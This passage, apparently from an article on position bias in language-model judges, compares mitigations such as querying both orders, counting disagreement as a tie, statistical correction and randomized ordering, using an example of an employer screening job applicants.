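| Y always first | 1 | 30% | 70% | 0% |
| Random order | 1 | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0% |
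| Both orders, with disagreement counted as a tie | 2 | 28.5% | 3.5% | 68% |
| 50 calls in each order, with the majority deciding | 100 | Over 99.9% | Under 0.1% | Almost 0% |

Averaging over both orders recovers the model's preference only if the answers contain enough information. At temperature 0, each applicant wins in one of the two orders, however often the employer repeats the calls. Yin and colleagues therefore recommend repeated calls at a higher temperature. This costs far more than a single call and may not be worth it when the preference is slight and nobody knows whether it reflects a real difference between the applicants.

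Counting disagreement between the two orders as a tie takes only two model calls and rarely selects the applicant the model rates lower. But someone else must then decide most close cases, and an employer who breaks ties by always taking the first-listed applicant brings the order bias back. Agreement between the two orders doesn't prove a real preference, since a model choosing at random would pick the same winner in both orders half the time.

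A statistical correction can reduce the number of calls needed when a judge compares many texts. *DIAL* (2026) estimates the order effect from the whole set of comparisons and separates it from the preferences. The simplest models of this kind add a fixed amount to the log-odds that the first text wins. They would work poorly if the direction of the order effect changes with quality, as it did in the résumé and colour tests, because one number can't represent a bias towards the first option when both are good and towards the second when both are poor.

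Yin and colleagues also suggest treating a strong preference for the first option as a sign that both options are good. This looks unreliable, since moving the article alone reversed the direction of the order effect for some of the summary judges. Order can still matter when a judge scores each text separately. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that the order in which a scoring guide lists the possible scores affects which score the judge gives.

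Randomizing the order requires no extra model runs and makes the totals fair. Suppose an employer has 1,000 pairs of equally good applicants, each with one man and one woman, and the model picks whoever comes first 90% of the time. If women come first in half the pairs, they win 450 of those 500 and 50 of the other 500, so men and women each win 500. An audit of the totals would not reveal that a woman's chance of being picked is 90% if she comes first and 10% if she comes second. Running the pairs again in the opposite order would change the winner in about 820 of the 1,000.

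When two applicants are equal, this is a lottery, which some employers might accept if they knew they were running one. It is harder to defend when one applicant is slightly better, as in the example with X and Y, where Y gets the job 37.5% of the time. Random order is still better than a fixed one. If every employer listed applicants alphabetically, the same people would be listed second each time, whereas separate random draws spread that disadvantage among applicants.

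Drawing a separate random order for each decision protects people less when models can see each other's choices. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), most models that chose independently from a list showed only a small order effect, smaller than people's. But when later models see what earlier ones recommended, even a small effect can lead the whole group to favour whatever happened to be at the top of the list early on.
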